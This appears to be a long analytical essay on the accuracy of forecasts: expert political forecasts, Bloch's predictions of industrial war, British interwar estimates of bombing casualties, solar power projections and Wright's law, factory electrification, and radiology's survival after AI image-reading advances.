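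Experts who call a failed forecast "almost right" should also be willing to call a successful one "almost wrong." Tetlock's hedgehogs generally were not, and they also rejected the near-miss defense when rivals used it, which suggests it was a bad excuse. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs benefited because they had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only when he made the credit implausibly large.

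### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock also ran a small side project on much longer forecasts, which he and three co-authors could not finish scoring until 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, whether through secession or between states. The questions left out countries with obvious answers, such as Iceland, and covered 21 nuclear candidates in each year and 40 possible border changes.

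The study used Brier scores, which square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

| Question | Share that happened | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always saying "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
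| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than the others. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, against 52% from everyone else. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, while the others were wrong 37 times out of 83. Specialists on borders and secession had no such advantage. They gave the border changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the others did.

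Tetlock and colleagues suggest that well-understood engineering determines what building a bomb requires, but that no comparable principles exist for when a state will lose territory. This explanation fits the reasoning of one forecaster, who wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster worried about South Asia and North Korea, judging nationalism there stronger than international sanctions, and put North Korea 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. A weapons program takes years and leaves traces such as reactors, while secession can depend on a referendum campaign or on what one leader will accept. As forecasts got longer, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

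The study also tested the "almost right" defense by rescoring the forecasts as if some near misses had happened. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the nuclear specialists' advantage. Border specialists still had no advantage when Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan was treated as having seceded. Assuming a nuclear war changed the scores much more. In 1997 the nuclear specialists had put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the others, so they scored better when no war came. Had there been one by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). Forecasters who give rare disasters a lower probability than their colleagues do will therefore score better until one occurs.

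The study lists many of its own weaknesses. The samples were small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the forecasters decided for themselves whether they counted as specialists. They worked quickly, at about one country a minute. The scale had no values between 0 and 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. The subjects were deliberately slow-moving, to give forecasters a chance, and the study describes the period as placid. The nuclear result is even more fragile because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other, so they were hardly independent cases. The specialists probably did know more, but three countries are too few to show by how much.

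### The manner of change

Almost none of these questions asked how a change would happen. The border question counted a change made by "military force and/or political negotiations," so an expert who expected Russia and Ukraine to redraw their border by treaty would have received the same score as one who expected an invasion. Similarly, a question on whether a ruling party will keep or lose its position does not cover whether the losers will leave quietly. Tetlock's scores therefore cannot show whether forecasters are better or worse at predicting how a change will happen than at predicting whether it will.

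Two forecasters can get the same score for opposite mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two in 1997. One thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of having the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of having the bomb if it does. Both therefore put the chance that it survives and has the bomb at 18%, and because North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006, both would score 0.67. But one was badly wrong about the regime and the other about the weapons program. To tell them apart, Tetlock would have had to ask how likely North Korea was to survive, and then how likely it was to have the bomb if it survived.

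## Industrial war: Bloch on the trenches, planners on the bomber

A forecaster can accurately describe what an event would be like and still be wrong about whether it will happen. In 1898, after eight years of study, the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch published six volumes on the future of war. He described a war between Europe's great powers in detail, including its trenches and food shortages, and concluded that no such war could take place.

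### From the rifle to revolution

Bloch's argument reached English readers in 1899 in an abridgement, *Is War Now Impossible?*, which opened with a long interview by the journalist W. T. Stead. Bloch started from the infantry rifle. The bullets of 1870 flew in a high curve and passed over most of the people between the marksman and the target. The new small-caliber bullet flew almost flat and would hit anyone standing in its path over the first 660 yards. A soldier with a magazine rifle could fire about twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. He also carried 170 cartridges, up from 84 in 1877, and smokeless powder kept him hidden while he fired. Artillery had improved even more. A shell that used to burst into 19 to 30 pieces now burst into 240.

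These changes helped entrenched defenders far more than attackers. Bloch calculated that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards, so an attacker would need eight men for every defender. He therefore expected everyone to dig in, and wrote that "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle." The two armies would be separated by a belt of ground about a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive. Commanders would at first attack in the old way, with terrible slaughter, and then give up, and the war would turn into a siege along whole frontiers.

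Bloch thought the outcome would then depend on food and money. He expected ten million men under arms and put the cost of keeping them at £4 million a day. At that rate, one year would cost more than all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878. Germany already lacked home-grown bread for 102 days of the year, and Britain grew only enough for three months. Mobilization would take workers from the farms and fill the railways with troops. Food prices would double while people lost their jobs in the industrial towns, where socialists were strongest. Bloch expected famine, bankruptcy and revolution to end the war before either side could win it by fighting.

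Bloch concluded that war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide." In November 1899 a reviewer in The Spectator noticed that by "impossible" he meant only that rulers and peoples who understood the costs would never fight. Bloch was inconsistent about how far to trust them to avoid war. He told Stead flatly that there would be no war in the future, but his preface warned that the ruinous cost was no guarantee against a sudden outbreak.

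### 1914 to 1918

By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea, and until March 1918 no attack moved the line by more than about ten miles. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army lost more than 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing. The Allied blockade and the loss of farm labor left Germans so short of food that several hundred thousand civilians died. Revolution overthrew the Russian monarchy in 1917 and the German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies in 1918.

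*The Great War* (2016), an essay in the bulletin of the German Historical Institute London, argues that readers could have predicted the war from Bloch's six volumes. Bloch did foresee the deadlock and the hunger, but he was wrong about several other things. He expected one or two massacres to stop commanders from ordering frontal attacks, but the attacks continued for four years. He said ammunition would never run short, yet by early 1915 all the main armies were short of shells. On the Eastern Front, where fewer troops held a much longer line, armies advanced and retreated hundreds of miles. The war also ended in a military decision, after the Allies had learned to combine artillery, tanks and aircraft and American troops had arrived in large numbers.

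Bloch also greatly underestimated how much hardship people would put up with. He believed modern Europeans were too nervous and excitable to bear hunger and bereavement for long. But governments borrowed, printed money and rationed food, women took over much of the work, and most of the warring countries kept fighting for years. He thought Russia could bear a war best because it grew more grain than it ate, but Russia was the first great power to collapse. The revolution of 1917 began with bread riots in Petrograd, which broke out partly because the railways could not bring enough grain to the cities. Bloch had told Stead that military traffic would make it hard to move food within Russia, but he did not allow for this when he compared the powers.

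Bloch's conclusion that there would be no war failed for a different reason. He had shown that war would be ruinous and inferred that governments would see this and avoid it. American analysts later made the same mistake about a coup in Moscow. Bloch had good evidence to the contrary. He told Stead that a French minister, Burdeau, had appointed economists to study how the population would eat during a war, and that the inquiry stopped when the military objected. In 1914 most war plans assumed a victory within months, so the costs Bloch had listed hardly entered into the decision to go to war. He had hoped to prevent the war by describing it. Eurozine's *Overcoming war* calls him the intellectual father of the 1899 peace conference at The Hague, but the conference failed to limit armies.

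### The knock-out blow

The Italian general Giulio Douhet accepted that firepower now favored the defender on the ground, and saw this as a reason to fly over the trenches. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), he argued that nothing could stop a determined bomber force, and that whichever side first struck the other's cities with explosives, fire and gas would break the population's will before the armies had done much fighting.

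*Facing Armageddon* (2008), a post on the history blog Airminded, describes a similar belief, widespread in Britain, that a sudden "knock-out blow" from the air would force the government to surrender within days or weeks. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the cabinet, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." Two years later Winston Churchill told the House that bombing would drive three or four million people out of London into the open country.

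In *Problems of Social Policy*, a volume of the British official history of the war, Titmuss (1950) traced how officials turned these fears into the numbers of hospital beds and coffins they had to plan for. The famous estimate dates from 1937, when the Committee of Imperial Defence was working out what compensation the state might owe to victims of air raids. It assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000.

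The committee reached such figures by multiplying the tons of bombs by a fixed number of casualties per ton. Officials used 50 casualties per ton and assumed that one in three would die. Its totals therefore imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties × ⅓ killed = 600,000 deaths

The tonnage estimates came from the Air Staff, who kept raising them. According to Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Attack*, the committee heard in 1922 that an enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London. The Air Staff estimated 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937, when they thought the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. These were estimates of what the German air force might be able to drop if it devoted itself to bombing Britain.

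The figure of 50 casualties per ton came from sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Titmuss lists its faults in *The Expected Consequences*. Two raids caused more than 40% of the casualties, and a disaster at a printing works accounted for 123 of the 1,088 casualties. Another 130 people were victims of British anti-aircraft shells, and 28 were hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. The Air Staff also counted 21 tons of bombs, while the official history of the air war gave about 24½. Without the shell and shelter casualties, and with the higher tonnage, the figure falls to about 38. By 1937 most senior officials who used the number no longer knew where it came from.

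In March 1938 bombers dropped 42 tons on Barcelona and reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, so the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after first using that figure, it received a report on almost all the bombing of Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War. Those raids killed 3.5 people and injured 13.7 for each of the 730 tons dropped, close to the 3.7 killed and 12.6 injured per ton in the London region between January and May 1941. The Home Office had almost exactly the right number in 1939, before the Second World War began, but Titmuss could not establish whether the other ministries ever saw it.

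### What the bombs did

| | Planners' figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped on Britain | 36,000 tons in sixty days | 71,000 tons in the whole war |
| Deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | About 13,000 in September and October 1940, about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Psychiatric cases | 3 to 4 million in six months | No clear rise |
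| Houses destroyed | 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
| Houses damaged | 1 to 2 million in the first year | About 3.5 million in the whole war |

The estimate of 600,000 deaths was about ten times too high for the whole war and more than forty times too high for the first sixty days of heavy bombing. Overy, a historian of the bombing war, estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in all of Europe between 1939 and 1945.

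Titmuss blames the casualty rate for most of the error, and the figures support him. Over the whole war the Germans dropped about twice the tonnage assumed in the sixty-day estimate but killed a tenth as many people as it predicted. A ton of bombs killed 0.9 people on average, while the planners had assumed 16.7. In the large cities a ton killed four or five people, so the planners' rate was about four times too high even there. The remaining error, a factor of about five, probably came mostly from bombs that fell on thinly populated places.

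Planners had also greatly overestimated the enemy's speed and accuracy. They feared that close to 10,000 tons of bombs would fall on London in the first fortnight, more than German piloted aircraft dropped on the city in the whole war. The mass raids began in September 1940, a year later than planners expected, after the conquest of France had given the Germans bases nearby. By then radar and fast fighters, neither of which existed when Baldwin spoke, were inflicting heavy losses on daylight raids. The Germans switched mainly to bombing at night, when most bombers did get through but their crews could seldom hit a particular target. The Ministry of Home Security later found that a ton dropped by day caused about 50% more casualties than a ton dropped by night.

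Evacuation and shelters also saved lives, so the forecast helped to make itself wrong, as forecasts of race war may have done in South Africa. This effect was limited, though. If a quarter of a city's people leave, casualties per ton should fall by about a quarter, but the actual rate was about two-thirds below the forecast.

The planners expected gas to make up a quarter of the tonnage. Both sides held large stocks, but neither used them on the other's cities, probably because each feared retaliation in kind. The planners could not have predicted Hitler's restraint by calculating what the German air force could carry.

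### The panic that did not come

In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's estimates, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses within six months. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found almost no evidence behind this fear. Officials had pointed to the crowds of 100,000 or more, and once as many as 300,000, who sheltered in the London Underground during the raids of 1917–18, but going underground during an air raid is sensible.

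Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that during the raids of 1940–41 fewer people attended clinics and hospitals with neurotic illnesses, suicides fell, and drunkenness fell by more than half. In November 1940 about six Londoners in ten were sleeping in their own homes. In some bombed cities thousands of people walked out to the countryside each evening. This alarmed the authorities, but the people who left missed no more work than those who stayed.

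These figures may make the population look healthier than it was. *‘Between-time stories’*, an article on waiting and care in wartime, notes that admissions to psychiatric hospitals fell while stomach complaints apparently caused by anxiety rose sharply. In 1942 the psychoanalyst Edward Glover complained that a myth of no neurosis had replaced the myth of mass neurosis. Jones, Woolven and Wessely (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little sign in the contemporary evidence that admissions for mental illness had increased, but left open how many cases doctors recorded as ulcers or heart trouble. They suggest that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital and that planners had underestimated how well people adapt. So there was probably some hidden distress, but nothing like three million people unable to function.

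### What the forecast did to policy

The forecast had large effects before any bombs fell. Jones (2016), in *Air raids and the crowd*, notes that the authorities issued 38 million gas masks in the autumn of 1938. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939, and the Home Office considered mass graves because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. The head of the London police asked for 17,000 soldiers to prevent panic at stations. Churchill later wrote that a quarrel with Hitler obliged the cabinet to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in London. That fear weighed on the government during the Munich crisis of 1938, when Britain agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Britain was also poorly armed, and few of its people wanted to fight.

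Officials prepared for mass death but neglected the homeless. Titmuss calculates in *Arithmetic of Stress* that a ton of high explosive on a large city made about 80 people homeless temporarily and 35 permanently. By June 1941 about 2¼ million people had been homeless for some period, and the authorities had far too few places ready to feed and house them. Titmuss concludes that the bombs did more damage to houses per ton than the government had expected. Scaling down the whole forecast would have made this underestimate worse.

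### Hamburg, Tokyo and the atomic bomb

Defenders of the air prophets can reply that the prophets were early. The social scientist Barbara Wootton took this view in *The War and the People* (1950), a review of Titmuss's book, writing that the casualty forecasts seemed to fit "the next war but one." Allied bombers killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg in July and August 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in February 1945. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. The atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed well over 100,000 by the end of the year. Across Japan, bombing killed perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 people in less than six months.

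Bombing killed roughly four people per ton of bombs in Hamburg, about the same as in London, and about six in Dresden. London lost about 30,000 people over the whole war, while Hamburg and Dresden each lost a similar number within days because the Allies dropped thousands of tons on them at once. The rate exceeded the planners' 16.7 only in Tokyo, where some 1,700 tons of mostly incendiary bombs fell on crowded wooden houses and killed roughly 50 people per ton. The fixed rate was still a poor guide in 1945, but Douhet was right that a large enough force could destroy a city almost overnight.

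His claim about morale was less accurate. Germans went on fighting until Allied armies had overrun most of their country. Japan surrendered without an invasion of its main islands, days after the atomic bombings, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still disagree about which mattered more.

### Why Bloch could infer the form of war

Bloch's numbers were often no better than the Air Staff's. He expected armies to adopt rifles of 3 or 4 millimeters that would be forty times as effective as those of 1870, and no army did. But his main conclusion did not depend on accurate numbers. If rifle and shell fire made it far harder to cross open ground than to hold a trench, soldiers would dig in and attacks would stall, whether the new rifle was five times deadlier than the old one or forty. The Air Staff forecast total casualties by multiplying the expected tonnage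 of bombs by a casualty rate, so errors in the two figures compounded. If both were three times too high, the forecast would be nine times too high.

Bloch also had more evidence than the Air Staff. Armies had tested the range and penetration of their rifles many times, and he had recent wars to study. In 1877 improvised earthworks at Plevna, in Bulgaria, had held up the Russian army for months. In a civil war in Chile in the 1890s, companies with modern rifles each put 82 opponents out of action, against 34 for companies with old ones. The Air Staff relied on raids by a few slow aircraft on one city, and the government had refused to pay for research into high explosive and incendiary bombs. The planners also had a duty to consider the worst that might happen, which made sense for ordering hospital beds but was a poor basis for a forecast. Titmuss observes that statements of possibility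 sometimes came to be treated as statements of fact.

Scientists forecast bombing much better once they had measurements. In June 1940 J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data on the destructiveness of bombs to predict what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, and happened to choose Coventry. According to a government account, the damage and casualties from the raid on Coventry that November matched their forecast exactly. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers came and that they dropped half the expected number of bombs. Each bomb therefore did about twice the predicted harm, but this error was still much smaller than the planners', who were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

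Not everyone with good data reached Bloch's conclusion. The Russian war ministry had experts examine his book, and they recommended it to staff officers, but General Dragomirov, a veteran commander, still insisted that the bayonet would decide battles. Most general staffs knew how far a rifle could shoot but still planned for quick victories. Bloch was unusual in tracing the consequences beyond the battlefield to agriculture and finance.

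Bloch and the air planners both wrongly expected civilians to break down quickly under hardship. Bloch's prediction of trench warfare also held only for the weapons he had considered. In May 1940 German tanks, working closely with aircraft, broke through the French front and reached the Channel in ten days, and France asked for an armistice in the sixth week.

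## Solar power, factory electricity and radiology: errors about speed

Unlike the British air planners of the 1930s, who overestimated what a new technology could do in sixty days, the International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated what solar power could do in twenty years. In 2009 the IEA, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts (GW) to 244 GW by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach theirs only in full sun. The Economist pointed out in 2024 that the world had passed 244 GW in 2016.

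Forecasters could easily see the direction of change in solar power, factory electricity and radiology, but they had trouble judging its pace. Hardly anyone doubted that solar power would grow. Electric motors were clearly a better way to drive factory machines than steam engines, and by 2016 software was clearly learning to read medical scans.

### Solar power and the flat line

Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra comparing the IEA's successive projections with actual installations. In its central scenario, the agency projected that annual installations would stay near their latest level. A year later installations had risen, so the agency raised its starting point and again projected little change.

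The IEA's defense is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The central one showed what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had announced and did nothing more. That excuses some of the error, but commercial analysts, who were not bound by this assumption, also underestimated solar growth. According to PV Tech, the research firm BloombergNEF expected in 2019 that the world would add between 124 and 157 GW of solar in 2021. Its competitor Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. A study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, summarized by pv magazine, found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those of solar growth much too low.

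| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | 244 GW in total by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW added in 2021 | About 175 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 125 GW added in any year to 2024 | About 540 GW in 2024 |
| IEA, 2025 | Nearly 600 GW added in 2025 | More than 600 GW |

### Wright's law

A flat line leaves out the effect of each sale on the price of the next panel. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalizes this: the cost of a product falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, which means everything ever made and not the output of one year. If the product costs *c*₁ when manufacturers have made *x*₁ units, its cost after *x* units is

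*c* = *c*₁ × (*x* / *x*₁)^(−*b*)

The learning rate is the share by which the cost falls with each doubling, and it equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). The long-run learning rate for solar panels is about 20%, so *b* is about 0.32.

At the end of 2012 the world had about 100 GW of solar panels, including about 30 GW added that year at roughly a dollar per watt. The table shows how long the next few doublings of that total would take if the world kept adding 30 GW a year, as in an IEA flat-line forecast, and if the total grew by 30% a year.

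| Cumulative total | Cost per watt | Years needed, 30 GW added every year | Years needed, total growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 GW | $0.80 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 400 GW | $0.64 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 800 GW | $0.51 | 23 | 7.9 |
| 1,600 GW | $0.41 | 50 | 10.6 |

Both columns start with 30 GW in the first year. With flat additions, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the cost soon barely falls. With steady growth, the cost falls by about 8% a year, and cheaper panels attract the buyers who keep the growth going. The world reached 800 GW around the start of 2021 and 1,600 GW around the end of 2023, very close to the last column.

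The price of solar panels fell even faster than a 20% learning rate implies. According to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*, total installed capacity reached about 2,800 GW in 2025. At that capacity, Wright's law would put the price at about 34 cents per watt, but wholesale buyers were paying around 10 cents, partly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

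Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, measured how reliable such trends are. They tested a rule closely related to Wright's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year regardless of production. For 53 technologies, they projected the trend from past dates using only the prices known at the time, then compared the forecasts with later prices. After adjusting for how erratic each technology's price was, they found that the errors followed a single pattern, with the typical squared error growing in proportion to τ + τ²/*m*, where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* the number of years of data. With 20 years of data, that gives 6.25 for a forecast five years ahead and 40 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about two and a half times as large at twenty years as at five. The two rules give almost the same forecasts when production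 grows steadily. In 2018, Lafond and others found that a similar method worked reasonably well for Wright's law itself on 51 products.

Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022) then applied Wright's law to the whole energy system in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*. They collected 2,905 energy and climate model projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Their own forecasts implied that a fast switch to solar, wind and batteries would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to burn fossil fuels.

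Critics question how much of the fall in costs described by Wright's law comes from experience. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that because output usually rises over time, the data cannot separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, so estimates of learning are too high. In a 2006 study of solar panels, Gregory Nemet attributed most of the fall in cost to larger factories, more efficient cells and cheaper silicon, and found only a weak link to accumulated experience. To isolate the effect of experience, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied production in the Second World War, when military need drove output regardless of price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience.

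These objections matter a great deal to a government that wants to know whether a subsidy will lower prices, but less to a forecaster, who only needs the trend to last. The forecaster's main problem is that collections of past technologies consist mostly of ones that people kept making because they were improving. Such collections underrepresent cases like French nuclear reactors, which became more expensive as France built more of them. Panels are also a shrinking part of the cost of solar electricity, and land, wiring and labor have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

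The IEA eventually raised its projections sharply. In its 2024 outlook, solar generation quadruples by 2030 and solar becomes the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). But in 2025 the agency became more cautious. *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that it expected about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030, with annual installations slowing slightly after 2025. That averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2025. The same article reports that in the scenario that counts only existing policies, annual additions stay around their 2024 level until 2035.

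The agency is again forecasting flat annual additions, and its record with such forecasts is poor. Its reason is better this time, since it cites the growing difficulty of fitting solar power into electricity grids, and growth in additions did slow to about 12% in 2025. When panels already supply much of a region's midday power, another panel is worth little without storage or new transmission lines, however cheap it is.

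### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers seemed to do so little for productivity. David thought they should look at electricity. Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, and electric motors were on sale in the same decade. But in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machines in American factories. They supplied about a quarter in 1909, a little over half in 1919 and about four-fifths in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew slowly until the First World War. David calculated that it grew about five percentage points a year faster between 1919 and 1929 than in the decade before, and that the spread of electric motors explained about half of the difference.

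The layout of the factories explains much of the delay. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Shafts lose power with distance, so owners built compact factories several floors high and put the machines that needed the most power nearest the engine. The whole system had to turn even when only one machine was in use, and friction often wasted a third or more of the power.

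The first factory owners to buy an electric motor usually put it where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else, which saved some fuel. Later owners tried "group drive," in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The largest gains came with "unit drive," which gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could occupy a single floor under a lightweight roof, with skylights and cranes to move heavy parts. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop or rearrange one part of the plant without halting the rest.

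To get those benefits, an owner had to put up a new building. David argued that few owners would replace a building that still made money, and that industries already building new plants, such as electrical machinery and cars, moved first. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design for unit drive, and they gained most of that experience after 1900. Someone who understood the motor perfectly in 1890 and expected productivity to surge by 1900 would have been about twenty years too early.

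Later work has weakened parts of this account. The forty-year delay looks shorter if it is counted from when motors became a good buy. Practical alternating-current motors arrived only around 1890, and power companies could not sell cheap electricity on a large scale until well into the twentieth century, when they had big steam turbines and many customers. David and Gavin Wright added another cause in 1999. War and then immigration laws cut off the supply of cheap labor after 1914, and higher wages gave manufacturers a strong reason to reorganize just when cheap power was available.

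In 2014 Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared electrification in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found little evidence of a general gain in productivity. If motors and redesigned factories had been enough, other countries should have had a boom like the American one. The description of how factories changed has held up well, but the size and 1920s timing of the American gain probably depended a good deal on American conditions, so nobody could have predicted the date from the motor alone.

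### Radiology after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic's fuller version of the remark shows he allowed that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates the prediction from the advice. The distinction matters because software could learn to read scans without putting radiologists out of work.

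Hinton was early but not far wrong about AI's ability to read scans. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a free program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 about three-quarters of some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices were for radiology. Most of the radiology devices look for one condition in one type of image.

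Newer systems draft the whole report. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Harrison.ai trained on about 6.5 million imaging studies. It was the only system the company tested that met the passing standard on a simulation of part of the examination for British radiologists. The company's own results deserve some caution, but the Mass General Brigham hospital group and the American College of Radiology evaluated the previous version in 2025. Reviewers judged its reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, against 79.6% for radiologists' reports. Neither version is cleared for use on patients.

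General-purpose models have improved even faster. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a benchmark of difficult cases on which radiologists scored 83% in September 2025 and the best model about 30%. In the 2026 edition, which had 200 cases and 16 models, the most accurate model almost matched the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists kept a clear lead on a score that also penalizes confident mistakes, with 988.7 points out of 2,000 against 758 for the best model.

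Meanwhile, hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 positions were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) put average pay at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. A later survey of doctors by the medical news site Medscape put it at $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year.

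Radiology is still training many new doctors. Diagnostic radiology programs offered 1,208 training places in 2025, a record at the time, and 1,239 in 2026, according to NRMP's *Main Match Results and Data 2026* (2026), the official statistics on how new American doctors are assigned to hospitals. Including interventional radiology, the 2026 total was 1,478, up 5%. However, Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) notes that the pool of applicants shrank. Programs left 25 diagnostic places empty, compared with one in 2022, and the number of diagnostic places has grown more slowly since 2022 than the number across all specialties.

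### Why the jobs survived the software

Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, March 2026) reported that a report-drafting model made reading chest X-rays 18% more efficient in preliminary data. A gain of that size on every scan would save radiologists like those in the study about 5% of their working day.

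Even software that read every scan would leave radiologists with 64% of their work. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 56%, since 1 ÷ 0.64 is about 1.56. Scans have increased that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year, and the hospital laid off none of them. Between 2000 and 2008, American doctors ordered 60% more imaging per insured patient, because results came back sooner and a scan became worth ordering in more cases. Caseloads rose another 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

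The calculation depends heavily on the 36%, an old figure for hospital staff. Many radiologists now work remotely and read scans nearly all day. For someone who spends 80% of the day reading, the number of scans would have to rise fivefold to replace the lost work, so demand alone would not protect those jobs, and law and insurance protect them more.

The US Food and Drug Administration mainly requires companies selling software that assists doctors to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. Companies selling software that works without a doctor must also show that it will reject scans it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few autonomous programs to have met this standard. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it sends poor-quality images to a specialist. A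 company that retrains its model needs new approval.

Mousa reports that diagnostic errors account for about a third of American medical malpractice payouts. Insurers fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients, and many of their contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that stopped using radiologists would therefore lose its malpractice cover and much of its income.

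Performance in hospitals also lags behind performance in tests. A model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data, so each hospital has to check it again. Doctors also read scans differently when a computer advises them. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection on mammograms in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of them. In a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. In an experiment, doctors reading films without the computer's prompts caught 68% of the cancers. Doctors who read the same films with the prompts caught about half, probably because many assumed that a film without a prompt was clear.

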